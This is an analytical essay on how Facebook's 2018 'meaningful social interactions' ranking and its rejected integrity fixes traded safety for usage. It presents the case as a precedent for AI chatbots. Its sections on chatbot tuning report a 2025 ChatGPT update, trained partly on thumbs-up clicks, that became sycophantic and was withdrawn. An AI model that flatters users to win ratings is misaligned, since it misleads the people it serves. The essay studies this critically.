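# Facebook's trade-offs between integrity and engagement as a precedent for AI chatbots

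## How feeds and chatbots are tuned, and where the Facebook evidence comes from

Software decides the order of the posts from friends, groups and pages that users see in Facebook's News Feed. In January 2018, the company changed the ranking to prioritize interactions between users. According to internal documents that reached the press in 2020 and 2021, staff afterwards found harm and proposed changes, and in some cases managers refused or weakened those changes because they lowered use of the site. Companies that run AI chatbots, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT, now face a similar choice between what brings users back and what serves them. How well Facebook's case applies to chatbots depends on how alike the two kinds of software are and how strong the evidence in the documents is.

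Engagement is how much people use a product, measured by time spent, visits, comments, shares and messages. Sessions are the number of times users open Facebook, and retention is the share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month. "Integrity" is Facebook's word for reducing harmful, false or manipulative content, and integrity teams are the staff who do this.

### Ranking a feed

Facebook (2021) explained its ranking with an imaginary user called Juan. Since Juan last logged in, his friend Saanvi has posted a video of her morning run and a page he follows has posted an article about the Milky Way. When he opens the app, the system gathers everything that his friends, groups and pages have shared with him since then, plus older posts he never got to and posts he has seen that his friends have since started discussing. The pool averages more than 1,000 posts per user per day. Integrity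 checks run on all of them. A lightweight model then cuts the pool to about 500, and larger neural networks estimate, post by post, how likely Juan is to like it, comment on it or share it. The system turns those estimates into one number:

V = w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + wₖYₖ

V is the post's score, each Y is the predicted probability of one kind of reaction, and each w is that reaction's weight. Posts appear roughly in order of V, after a final pass that breaks up sequences such as several videos in a row.

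Changing the weights can change which post ranks higher. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that Juan has a 20 percent chance of liking Saanvi's video and a 1 percent chance of sharing it, while for the article the chances are 5 percent and 3 percent. If a like counts for 1 and a share for 5, the video scores 0.25 and the article 0.20. If a share counts for 10 instead, the article scores 0.35 and the video 0.30, though nothing about Juan or either post has changed.

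Facebook says it surveys people about which interactions they find meaningful and which posts are worth their time, and sets its weights accordingly. In a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pieced together the 2018 formula from the leaked documents and the company's public descriptions. He describes a list of weights that staff set by hand, with an adjustment for how close the user is to the person posting. Both accounts can be true, since staff can consult surveys and still choose the numbers themselves. But survey answers are one input to the weights, while the formula adds up reactions. Twitter later published its own formula, which another Knight Institute essay reproduces. It also multiplies probabilities by weights and adds the results.

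Narayanan argues that feeds predict reactions because a company's long-term goals, such as satisfied users or advertising revenue, give no feedback on a single placement. Nobody can measure how showing a user one article affected his satisfaction a year later, but the system records within seconds whether he clicked. Narayanan defines engagement, for this purpose, as any score that depends only on the user's moment-to-moment actions, and he treats it as a stand-in for the long-term goals, one that developers know is imperfect. Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that companies tune feeds for session length, engagement and daily return visits because these represent the attention they sell to advertisers.

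Integrity teams work on the same systems. Haugen, the former employee whose documents supply most of the evidence, distinguished hard interventions, such as deleting a post or an account, from soft ones, which make the platform as a whole less prone to spreading things fast. Demotion, which moves a suspect post further down the feed, is milder than deletion but can have a larger effect than it sounds. In a simplified simulation of a post passing from user to user, Narayanan found that cutting the chance of seeing it by 10 percent left its reach almost unchanged, while a cut of 20 percent reduced its reach tenfold. He warns against reading anything into the exact figures, but the simulation illustrates how a small change to a ranking rule can, past a threshold, have a large effect on what spreads, and presumably on the engagement that comes with it.

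### Tuning a chatbot

A chatbot writes its answers rather than sorting a pool of posts, and tuning shapes what it tends to write. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. They then use preference tuning, which trains the model towards the answers that people, or a model of their preferences, rate higher.

In the common version, raters see two answers, A and B, to the same question and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give every answer a score r such that

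P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

The predicted chance that raters will choose answer A is 50 percent when the two scores are equal and about 73 percent when A scores one point higher. Developers then adjust the chatbot over many rounds to raise its answers' scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Some methods skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly.

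This procedure doesn't count visits or minutes, and a paid rater comparing two answers about tax law has no reason to care whether anyone opens the app tomorrow. But ordinary users can also supply ratings, which makes the process more like Facebook's. ChatGPT has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently begun to use those clicks in training in a new way. That spring, the clicks were used in an update that made ChatGPT so sycophantic, or ready to flatter and agree, that the company withdrew it. A thumbs-up resembles Facebook's Like, and under Narayanan's definition it is engagement, a momentary action that stands in for a benefit nobody has measured. A company could go further and train on whether the user sent another message or came back the next day, which would make usage part of the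 chatbot's training, much as a weight makes it part of a feed's ranking.

Tuning yields several candidate versions, and the company has to pick one. OpenAI described its process in its May 2025 account of the failed update. It runs each candidate through offline evaluations, which are fixed test sets for mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Staff experts also spend time talking to the candidate, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks". The company then runs A/B tests with users.

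### A/B tests and launch rules

An A/B test gives different versions of a product to random groups of users and compares their behaviour. A launch rule is a condition that a change must meet before release, for example that it does not lower the number of sessions. Feeds and chatbots both go through A/B tests, so companies can accept or reject a change based on usage even where usage played no part in the weights or the training data.

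*Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, includes a leaked slide presentation from May 2018 called "Is Ranking Good?". In it, a Facebook employee wrote that so many experiments had favoured ranking that colleagues took its value as "an article of faith". Usage fell at once wherever the company switched ranking off, but the employee doubted that this proved ranking was good. A good ranking algorithm hides posts from people with whom a user has little in common, so the user can add them as friends with no downside. Friendship on the site then comes to mean very little, and people share less that is personal. A test that compares time spent in two groups over a few weeks can accurately measure the difference in usage, but it does not measure this change in friendship and sharing.

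Rare harms are harder to detect in an experiment than changes in usage. In a hypothetical test with a million users in each group, users open the app ten times a week on average, with a standard deviation of ten. The new version raises sessions by 0.3 percent, but it also raises a serious harm by a fifth, from 100 cases per million users to 120. The test would clearly detect the change in sessions, but chance alone could easily produce a gap of 20 cases. The analyst would have clear evidence that reversing the change would reduce sessions, but no clear evidence that it would reduce harm. In a social network, harm is even harder to measure because a reshared post can hurt someone in the other group or in neither. A launch rule that protects sessions therefore favours usage even when everyone who applies it cares about harm.

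Haugen described the effect to a Senate subcommittee in October 2021, in a hearing that appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023). She said Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had built a flat organisation driven by numbers, in which "the metrics make the decision", and that this was itself a decision for which he was responsible. She also thought a less toxic Facebook might earn more over five or ten years, because fewer people would quit. She conceded that nobody can test this, since no A/B test runs for ten years.

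OpenAI's failed update shows the same pressure at a chatbot company. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, which quotes OpenAI's own account, expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update because of "positive signals" from users who had tried it. The testers had only an impression to support their doubts, while the evaluations and user trial had produced figures in favor of launching.

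### Where the Facebook documents come from

Frances Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 as a product manager, working first on civic misinformation and then on counter-espionage. She disclosed internal documents to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, along with whistleblower reports (eight, by the count of Harvard's Shorenstein Center). The Wall Street Journal, whose reporter Jeff Horwitz worked with her, began a series on the documents in September 2021. Her lawyers gave Congress a redacted copy, which a consortium of news organisations then obtained. CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon* puts the consortium at 17 US organisations. Most of its stories appeared in late October as "the Facebook Papers", the same month the company renamed itself Meta.

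Anyone can now read much of the set. Gizmodo, a technology news site, reported that the full set has more than 1,300 documents and began releasing them in batches after outside experts had reviewed and redacted them. Harvard's Public Interest Tech Lab received the material anonymously in November 2021. Its searchable archive, FBarchive, opened to the public on 18 October 2023 with more than 800 documents and about 20,000 images, the earliest from 2016, according to The Journalist's Resource. Readers need only a free account to use it. The archive's count may be lower than Gizmodo's because the documents were counted differently or the set is smaller.

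The Wall Street Journal's report of May 2020 and The New York Times's report of that November drew on internal material and people inside the company, well before Haugen went public. Sophie Zhang, a data scientist whom Facebook dismissed that autumn, separately accused it of ignoring fake accounts used to undermine foreign elections. When a 2020 report agrees with one of Haugen's documents, each gives the other some support. The two are not wholly independent, though, because Horwitz, who reported on Haugen's documents, also co-wrote the Journal's 2020 report.

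The collection has limits as evidence. Haugen chose what went into it, and she told the senators that she could speak only for the documents she had disclosed, because Facebook had not released the rest of its research. When Cameron and colleagues published a series of notes on the 2018 metric, they left out two parts because these contained sensitive information. FBarchive removes the names of staff below top management, which protects them but makes it harder to judge how senior a writer was or how much they knew.

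Many of the documents give one person's view. Colleagues disagreed with "Is Ranking Good?" in its comments. In a December 2019 memo quoted by CBS News, a researcher wrote that Facebook had, for "business reasons," ignored what users said they wanted to see. The memo is good evidence of the researcher's view but weaker evidence of what managers were thinking. Even meeting minutes can leave the motive for a decision unclear. Haugen and Horwitz read the notes of one decision by Zuckerberg and could not work out why he had made it. Their best theory was that staff bonuses depended on the metric at stake, but Haugen stressed to the senators that this was only their interpretation.

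Haugen (2021), in *Statement of Frances Haugen*, went further than any single document, telling the subcommittee that Facebook had repeatedly faced conflicts between its profits and public safety and had "consistently resolved those conflicts in favor of its own profits". Facebook first responded by questioning her standing. In *Whistleblower to Senate*, Lena Pietsch, its director of policy communications, pointed out that Haugen had said more than six times in her testimony that she had not worked on the subject in question. That is a fair objection to treating her as an expert on children's mental health, but it does little to weaken the evidence in the documents, many of which any employee could open.

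Facebook denied the charge. "We do not and we have not prioritized engagement over safety," Monika Bickert, its head of global policy management, told the Associated Press in a story that Fortune carried on 25 October 2021. The company added that a selection from millions of documents could not support fair conclusions, that its critics were cherry-picking quotations, and that it had invested $13 billion and had more than 40,000 people working to keep users safe. It did not call any document false in these statements. The complaint about selection is reasonable as far as it goes, but only Facebook could have fully answered it, by publishing the rest. The spending and staffing figures do not show what Facebook did when a safety measure reduced usage, since a company can employ 40,000 people on safety and still reject one of their proposals because it lowers sessions.

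## The 2018 change to Facebook's News Feed

On 11 January 2018, Zuckerberg told Facebook's users that he was changing his product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more "meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). Inside the company, meaningful social interactions (MSI) became a point score for likes, reactions, comments and shares, and the teams' job was to raise that score. Facebook publicly explained the change mainly as a matter of well-being. Staff also had a business reason for it, which outsiders learned about in detail only when the documents leaked.

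### The public motive and the internal one

A month earlier, Facebook's researchers had acknowledged that too much passive scrolling can be bad for people, according to Nieman Lab, a Harvard site that covers journalism. Zuckerberg used the same idea to justify the change, writing that research linked contact with friends to happiness and health, and that watching videos or reading articles might not have the same effect. Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, explained how the new ranking would work in *Bringing People Closer Together*. The system would predict which posts a user might want to discuss with friends and place them higher. It would also rank posts from friends and family above public content, so Pages, the accounts of publishers and businesses, would lose reach. Pages whose posts people rarely reacted to or commented on would lose the most.

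Zuckerberg framed the change as a sacrifice, saying he expected time on the site and some measures of engagement to fall. Facebook had recently accepted one such loss. In its results for the last quarter of 2017, Facebook (2018) told investors that showing fewer viral videos, along with other changes, had cut time on the site by roughly 50 million hours a day. That was about 5 percent of the total, or a little over two minutes per daily user, by the figures in SiliconANGLE (2018), a technology news site. So the company did sometimes give up usage on purpose, but the time it gave up was probably less valuable to it. WGBH (2018), a Boston public broadcaster, quoted Zuckerberg saying that time spent interacting with people in the feed was more profitable than time spent passively consuming video. On the earnings call, which Fortune covered, he added that people who care about something are willing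 to see ads to experience it.

Part of the business case was therefore public from the start, but Zuckerberg's announcement did not dwell on the fact that the interactions he wanted were already shrinking. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, the Wall Street Journal's 2021 article on the change, Hagey and Horwitz reported from internal memos that comments, likes and reshares fell through 2017. "Original broadcast" posts, such as a photo and a few lines about a dog that has died, had been falling for years, and nothing staff tried seemed to stop it. Staff feared that users would eventually leave altogether. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that teams had studied the decline and never really worked out its cause, though they came to think that video and other professional content was probably part of it.

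That diagnosis suited both motives, since less professional video would be good for users and bring more comments. In an internal training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies, and then of the risk that people would leave an app that was bad for them. Facebook had to choose between the two motives only where posts drew comments by making people angry.

### How the points worked

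Facebook settled on the new goal in November 2017 and wanted a formula by the end of the year. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN Business article by Metz based on the Haugen documents, describes how staff chose the formula's numbers in just over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five of Facebook's largest countries, asking what feedback people found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the kind of interaction. Many put a low value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an exchange between the person resharing and that person's friends.

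Staff also studied experiments in which some posts received a few extra likes or comments, and used them to predict how many more original posts people would write after each kind of feedback. The weights therefore reflected partly what users said they valued and partly what kept them posting, a measure of usage.

The points for the first half of 2018 were:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
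| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation (RSVP) | 15 (Metz) or 30 (Hagey and Horwitz) |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

The two articles may draw on different versions of the score, which would explain their disagreement over RSVPs. Facebook counted a comment as "significant" if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. A message or reshare could also qualify by including a photo or video. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, which was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

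Take two invented posts whose interactions are all between friends, and suppose that points between friends count in full. The first gets 200 likes and scores 200. The second gets 20 likes, 10 angry reactions and 10 long comments:

20 × 1 + 10 × 5 + 10 × 30 = 370

The second post has 40 interactions to the first post's 200, but its score is nearly twice as high. The score would be the same whether its ten comments were congratulations on a new job or insults. The multipliers help a little. If the ten commenters were strangers to the person who posted, their comments would count for 90 instead of 300, and the post would score 160, less than the first. But the multiplier doesn't change how two posts compare when both reach strangers, as most publishers' posts do, so ten long comments from strangers still count for as much as 300 likes from strangers.

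This arithmetic adds up reactions that people have already made, and Facebook used such totals to measure how well the News Feed was doing. To order one user's feed, the system has to use predictions, as in the imaginary case of Juan. If the ranking weights matched the points, a 2 percent chance that Juan would write a long comment would add 0.6 to a post's score, the same as a 60 percent chance that he would like it.

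A chatbot company that counted messages as a sign of good conversation would have a similar problem, because a user who sends ten messages may be enjoying the exchange or trying to get the chatbot to correct a mistake.

Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that Facebook's survey work looked quite limited, since the note did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. That seems to be the main gap. People had said that comments from those close to them were meaningful, and the formula then gave 30 points to any comment that was long enough. A later note in the batch that Cameron and colleagues published concerns a plan to stop bullying, engagement bait and excessive comments from adding to the metric, which suggests that they had been adding to it until then.

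Facebook's spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was no "sea change", because the ranking had already taken likes, comments and shares into account. The ranking had used those signals before, but the Journal counted MSI among the biggest changes Facebook had made to it. The spokeswoman also said that Facebook had run three tests of the scale, at different strengths, on some users before launch.

### What happened to usage

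Hagey and Horwitz cite internal memos on the results of tests Facebook ran in August 2018. Time on the platform fell, as the company had predicted. Comments kept falling, but more slowly. The number of people using Facebook daily, which the Journal calls the "all-important" metric, mostly improved.

Metz found a somewhat more favorable account in an internal research note from November 2019 that reviewed 2018. The note called MSI "beneficial for most metrics" and listed gains in likes and comments between users, daily users, revenue and time spent on the News Feed. The two accounts disagree about time, unless time in the feed rose while time on the platform as a whole fell, and neither gives figures that would settle it. They agree on daily users, which rose in most of the tests, so the sacrifice Zuckerberg announced was at most a loss of time spent on Facebook.

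India was an exception. In April 2018, staff found that relying on MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users there, and they wrote that Facebook could make up the loss by relying less on the metric and recommending more videos. By the end of September, the company had identified 11 countries for a "more balanced strategy" that mixed MSI with video. The change was meant to reduce passive video, so this is fairly strong evidence that Facebook put daily use first when it conflicted with that goal. But Ethan Zuckerman, who studies media and social change at the University of Massachusetts, pointed out to Metz that people in Myanmar use Facebook more as a news service than as a personal network. A more charitable reading is that a feed built around friends may have served people worse in countries like that.

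By early 2019 the ranking team had concluded that MSI "was no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions" and that ranking public content was a better one. This wording describes meaningful interaction as a way to get people to open the app more often.

Users were less pleased with the new feed than the usage figures might suggest. Data scientists surveyed them repeatedly in the summer of 2018 and found that many thought the quality of their feeds had declined. According to one memo, the change had benefits, because posts from close connections were more trustworthy and more meaningful to users than posts from distant acquaintances. Hagey and Horwitz write that the emphasis on comments and reshares outweighed these benefits.

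The change ranked posts from friends and family higher and gave heavy weight to comments and reshares. The benefits described in the memo came from the first part and most of the complaints concerned the second, so in principle Facebook could have kept the first and softened the second. Staff later proposed reducing the weight on reshares, but Zuckerberg would not apply that fix broadly if it materially reduced MSI.

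### How publishers and parties adapted

Facebook advised newsrooms that wanted to do well under the new ranking to have journalists thank people and answer questions in the comments, according to *Advice from Facebook for reaching wider audiences after the latest newsfeed updates*, on the trade site journalism.co.uk. It also told them not to ask for likes or comments, because it treated such requests as engagement bait and demoted them. The rule did not cover headlines that provoked comments without asking for them.

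Publishers had reason to look for such gaps. According to the data firm Comscore, traffic fell between the second half of 2017 and the first half of 2018 by 13 percent at BuzzFeed, 12 percent at ABC News, 46 percent at Breitbart and 53 percent at Topix, a site known for its local forums. These figures cover traffic from all sources, and the falls may have other causes too, but Facebook had warned publishers to expect losses.

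In the autumn Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain. He cited a BuzzFeed post that listed 21 remarks and accused nearly all white people of making them. It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. Meanwhile, videos about the news and articles on self-care and animals did poorly. If all the comments on the post had been long enough to count as significant, they would have counted as much in the ranking as 480,000 likes from the same kinds of people. Peretti wrote that the ranking wasn't really rewarding meaningful interactions and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. He said junk science and gross images were also doing well.

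BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic, so Peretti had an interest in blaming the ranking. But an internal Facebook memo from November 2018, quoted by Metz, reported that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they drew more negative comments. Its author checked 13 other popular publishers and domains and found that the pattern held well beyond BuzzFeed. This is a correlation, and subjects that make people angry may also attract clicks for reasons unrelated to the ranking. Still, the author thought the incentive to provoke negative comments was clear enough to predict that some publishers would exploit it at the expense of their audiences. The author compared the result to fast food, which sells well until customers connect it with obesity.

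Political parties gave similar accounts. In an internal report of April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 percent negative, and explicitly attributed the shift to the algorithm change. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". Parties in Taiwan and India made comparable complaints, and some European parties said they had even shifted their policy positions towards what did better on Facebook.

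The 80 percent figure is a party's estimate of its own output, and neither the Journal nor CNN reports that anyone counted the posts. Parties that campaign nastily may also want to blame an algorithm. But they were admitting something unflattering, and parties in several countries gave similar accounts. I would put less weight on another figure in the Journal's article, a 43 percent rise in insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics. Constella Intelligence, a risk-protection firm, measured it over the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, and the clashes alone could explain much of the rise.

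"Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," a Facebook spokesman told the Journal, adding that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. The fuller statement in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* repeats the claim that engaging with friends and family is better for people's well-being than the alternative. Both claims may well be true. But Facebook's researchers had reported the narrower finding that publishers and parties were changing what they posted because of the ranking, and the history of partisanship has no bearing on that.

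Facebook's *Investments to Fight Polarization* (2020), a response to press criticism that May, listed the 2018 change first among the company's measures against polarization, on the grounds that the change ranked friends and family above news. By then, the researchers' report on the European parties was a year old. The post and the report are compatible if they describe different halves of the change, but readers of the post would not have learned about the half covered in the report.

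In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, rejected the charge that the company ignored inconvenient research and argued that some proposed fixes have downsides worse than the problem they address. That principle is reasonable, but how far it excuses Facebook depends on the downsides of each fix, which Clegg's post does not go through. There is some evidence about the downsides of one fix, giving the angry emoji less weight.

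### The weight on anger

Users can respond to a post with emoji such as "love", "haha", "sad" and "angry" as well as a like. From 2017 Facebook's ranking treated each of these reactions as worth five likes. According to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of a Washington Post report on the documents, Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji took an extra step and so signalled a stronger feeling. This reasoning applied equally to pleasant and unpleasant feelings. Zuckerberg had encouraged people to use the angry face on posts they disliked, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*, and those users would not have known that doing so could help spread the posts.

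An employee had asked early on whether the fivefold weight would fill the feed with more controversial than agreeable posts. This was one person's question, and in Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, a former integrity worker says that many of the leaked documents are off-the-cuff posts by people who had no part in the decision. But in 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

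Demoting harmful posts individually did not always work. Facebook could halve the score of a post its systems judged harmful, but a few posts scored as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to reach the top of the feed.

Facebook took until late 2020 to remove the weight on the anger reaction. A 2019 proposal to reduce the value of emoji reactions failed at the last moment. A staff member wrote that "the voice of caution" had won by not trying to distinguish one emotion from another. That December all reactions still had the same weight, although an employee pointed out that people in Myanmar took a "haha" on a serious post as an insult. In 2020 Facebook cut the value of each emoji reaction to 1.5 likes. The final proposal for the second half of that year, dated 31 July, set anger at zero. The employees who wrote it had asked the communications department whether zero or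 0.5 would be "more externally defendable", so public criticism was at least one of their considerations. A September post to staff gave the date of the change as around 1 October.

Facebook's data scientists found that after the cut, users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, and were as active on the site as before. Nieman Lab concluded that there had been no trade-off. That seems right for this one weight, and it means that for about three years Facebook tolerated a harm it could have reduced without measurably lowering usage.

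It is less clear how far the result extends to other fixes. Reason (2021), a libertarian magazine, objected to the coverage because "love" also counted for more than a like, and users clicked it 11 billion times a week against 429 million for "angry". This is a good reply to the claim that Facebook set out to promote anger, but it doesn't answer the data scientists, whose finding was about the posts that anger pushed up the feed, however few the clicks. The same numbers may also explain why the cut didn't reduce engagement, since there were about 26 loves for every angry reaction and Facebook kept a raised weight on "love". Comments were worth 30 points, and Facebook had changed the feed to revive them, so cutting their weight could have reduced engagement considerably.

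## Fixes that Facebook rejected, weakened or made temporary

Besides the cut to the weight on anger reactions, staff proposed changes between 2017 and 2021 to how Facebook handled reshares, how it ranked publishers and how much influence it gave the users who shared the most. Executives rejected some, weakened others and reserved one set for emergencies. Their reasons varied more than Haugen's charge that Facebook put profits before safety suggests, and in several cases Facebook disputes its staff's account.

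### Downstream MSI and the "material tradeoff"

In April 2019, a Facebook data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", reshared posts seen by people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. If Ben reshares Ana's rumour, for example, it is a deep reshare for any of Ben's friends who aren't friends with or following Ana. In a memo that Hagey and Horwitz quote, he wrote that harmful posts often went viral before Facebook could catch them, and he cited what publishers and political operatives had told the company about the ranking.

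His colleagues later focused on downstream MSI, the part of the ranking score that rewarded such chains. It raised a post in a user's feed if the system predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it passed from one resharer to the next. The invented figures below show how this could change what Juan, the imaginary user from Facebook's own explanation, sees first. They use the 2018 points for a like and a long comment, and leave out the closeness adjustment and the points for the reshare itself.

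| | Friend's puppy photo | Rumour about discarded ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Juan likes it (1 point) | 30% → 0.30 | 10% → 0.10 |
| Chance that he writes a long comment (30 points) | 1% → 0.30 | 1% → 0.30 |
| **Score from Juan's own reactions** | **0.60** | **0.40** |
| Chance that he reshares it | 0.2% | 4% |
| Points expected further down the chain if he does | 5 | 15 |
| **Downstream MSI** | **0.01** | **0.60** |
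| **Total** | **0.61** | **1.00** |

Downstream MSI moves the rumour above the photo to first place, although Juan is less likely to enjoy the rumour and 24 in 25 users would not pass it on.

In early tests, reducing downstream MSI for civic and health information cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. The integrity team then proposed extending it beyond those two categories and beyond the few countries, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar, where changes were already under way. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, presented this and several other ideas to Zuckerberg. In April 2020 she wrote to colleagues, "Mark doesn't think we could go broad." He was open to testing, she said, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Hagey and Horwitz don't give a figure for what counted as material.

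This fix could hardly meet that launch rule, because the rule judged it by the same points that it took away. Facebook's system predicts 1,000 points from showing the rumour to 1,000 people like Juan, including points from further down the chain, and 610 from showing them the photo. The fix can't push the rumour below the photo without losing 390 points. A chatbot company would have a similar difficulty if it judged a fix for flattery by users' thumbs-up ratings, since the flattery may have earned them.

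Zuckerberg had some reason to take a fall in MSI as a sign that friends were talking to each other less. But in the surveys behind the formula, many people had put a low value on having their posts reshared, and researchers had since written that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". The reward for long reshare chains was perhaps the part of the score least likely to measure anything meaningful.

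TIME's *Facebook Employees Found a Simple Way To Tackle Misinformation* describes a presentation to Zuckerberg in the same month, possibly at the same meeting. Integrity staff wanted to act against pages that built an audience by copying posts that had already gone viral, a tactic they called "manufactured virality". These pages accounted for 19 percent of all views of page content but 64 percent of views of misinformation from pages. By those figures, a view of one of their posts was seven to eight times as likely to be a view of misinformation as a view of another page's post. Staff told Zuckerberg that demoting the pages would not reduce how often people opened Facebook or how many likes they gave. After the meeting they wrote that, because of his feedback, they were "deprioritizing" the work in favour of projects with "a clearer integrity impact".

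Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, told TIME that the initial results had not shown a significant effect and that researchers were free to continue. Staff themselves had said they needed more research to know how much the change would help. At the same meeting Zuckerberg approved several of their other ideas, including "personalized demotions", which rank posts lower for a user based on that user's feedback. Some researchers noted that a crackdown might reduce MSI, but the presentation had forecast no loss of sessions or likes. The more likely explanation is that Zuckerberg doubted the fix would work, although the 64 percent figure was a good reason to test it.

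Staff also planned to test the broader change to downstream MSI. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal post, describes a one-month trial in most of the countries in the company's top "at-risk" tier, excluding the United States. One group of users would get a feed that slowed down posts moving quickly along a reshare chain. Another group's feed would demote posts at least two reshares deep, and a third group's would use no downstream MSI on any content. The team wanted tools for crises that did not depend on classifiers, the models that label posts by topic, because the civic classifier missed a lot of civic content in these countries. In the example, if the classifier failed to recognize the ballot rumour as civic, the rumour would keep its 0.60 points.

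The team also thought such general tools were "more defensible" because they changed how posts go viral and did not require a judgment on each one. It planned to measure inflammatory content and misinformation alongside "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions". Tracking the effect on growth was reasonable, and the plan set no limit on how far those metrics could fall. But under the rule Stepanov had reported, a large enough fall in MSI would presumably have kept the change as only an emergency tool.

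In August 2021, nearly a year and a half after Stepanov's memo, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely users were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, the vice president of engineering who oversaw the ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive categories such as politics the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. Staff had argued much the same in 2019. Since then, people who refused to accept the 2020 election result had used Facebook to organize protests that led to the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and users had told the company in surveys that they wanted less politics. According to a later Wall Street Journal report, excerpted on Election Law Blog, Facebook cut political content more than almost anyone knew, but did not stop recommending it entirely. The company thus accepted the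 trade-off that Zuckerberg had refused in 2020, at least for politics, once political content had itself become a liability.

### The "bad for the world" experiments

Facebook's staff sometimes adjusted a fix to protect usage before any executive had to reject it. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes experiments that engineers and data scientists wrote up internally in November 2020 under the title "P(Bad for the World)", where P stands for probability. The company had asked users whether particular posts they had seen were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to answer "bad" for posts that reached many people, which alarmed some employees.

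The team trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and demoted those posts. In early tests people saw less objectionable content, but they also opened Facebook less often. In a summary for colleagues, the team wrote that the results were good apart from the decrease in sessions, "which motivated us to try a different approach". In a second experiment it demoted more posts, but less strongly. This left a larger number of objectionable posts in people's feeds than the first version had, but sessions and time spent did not fall. Facebook approved the second version.

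The team redesigned its own proposal because it knew that executives watched sessions closely. Nobody vetoed it, so a count of refusals would miss this case. Roose and colleagues give no figure for the fall in sessions, so it is hard to judge how much usage the company was protecting. Users might also call an accurate report of a massacre bad for the world, and a model trained on such answers could demote important news along with abuse and hoaxes. Some of the lost visits may have come from people who wanted that news. That would be a good reason to refine the model, but it isn't the reason the team gave.

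Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, said that no change to the News Feed was "ever solely made because of its impact on time spent", and that the people who had talked to the reporters had no authority over decisions. Time spent could still have been one reason among several, and Osborne did not mention sessions, the figure that had fallen. His point about authority is relevant to the anonymous accounts in the article but not to the written summary.

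### The quality-news boost and other emergency measures

Facebook accepted stronger changes when it expected to reverse them. In the days after the November 2020 presidential election, employees showed Zuckerberg that false claims about the vote were going viral. They proposed giving more weight to "news ecosystem quality" (NEQ), a secret score that Facebook assigned to publishers based on signals about the quality of their journalism. NEQ normally played a minor part in the feed. Zuckerberg agreed to the proposal. Posts from CNN, NPR and The New York Times became more visible, and posts from hyperpartisan pages on the right and left, such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats, became less visible.

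The boost was one of Facebook's break-glass measures, temporary emergency changes that it had spent months preparing for a contested election. The following week, employees asked at a staff meeting whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, later told reporters, "There has never been a plan to make these permanent." John Hegeman, who ran the News Feed, said the company would study and learn from the changes. Facebook had withdrawn the boost by mid-December, the New York Times reported. Osborne called the boost a temporary step to limit inaccurate claims about the election, and said Facebook was still making sure people saw authoritative news.

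There is no direct evidence that Facebook ended the boost to protect usage. The employees who asked to keep it did not know how it would affect time spent, and Roose and colleagues report no test that settled the question. The New York Times also had an interest, as one of the publishers that gained readers from the boost. But because Facebook had labelled the boost temporary, managers could end it without finding anything wrong with it.

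Facebook gave its fullest defence of when it withdrew the measures in *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, an October 2021 message to staff that The New York Times' *Whistle-Blower to Accuse Facebook of Contributing to Jan. 6 Riot, Memo Says* (2021) attributed to Nick Clegg. He called the measures "blunt instruments" and compared them to closing all of a town's roads because of a threat in one neighbourhood. For example, Facebook had limited live videos that its systems predicted might relate to the election, which also affected many normal videos, including some unrelated to the election. Clegg wrote that the company withdrew the measures only when it saw a return to more normal conditions, left some running into February and made a few permanent.

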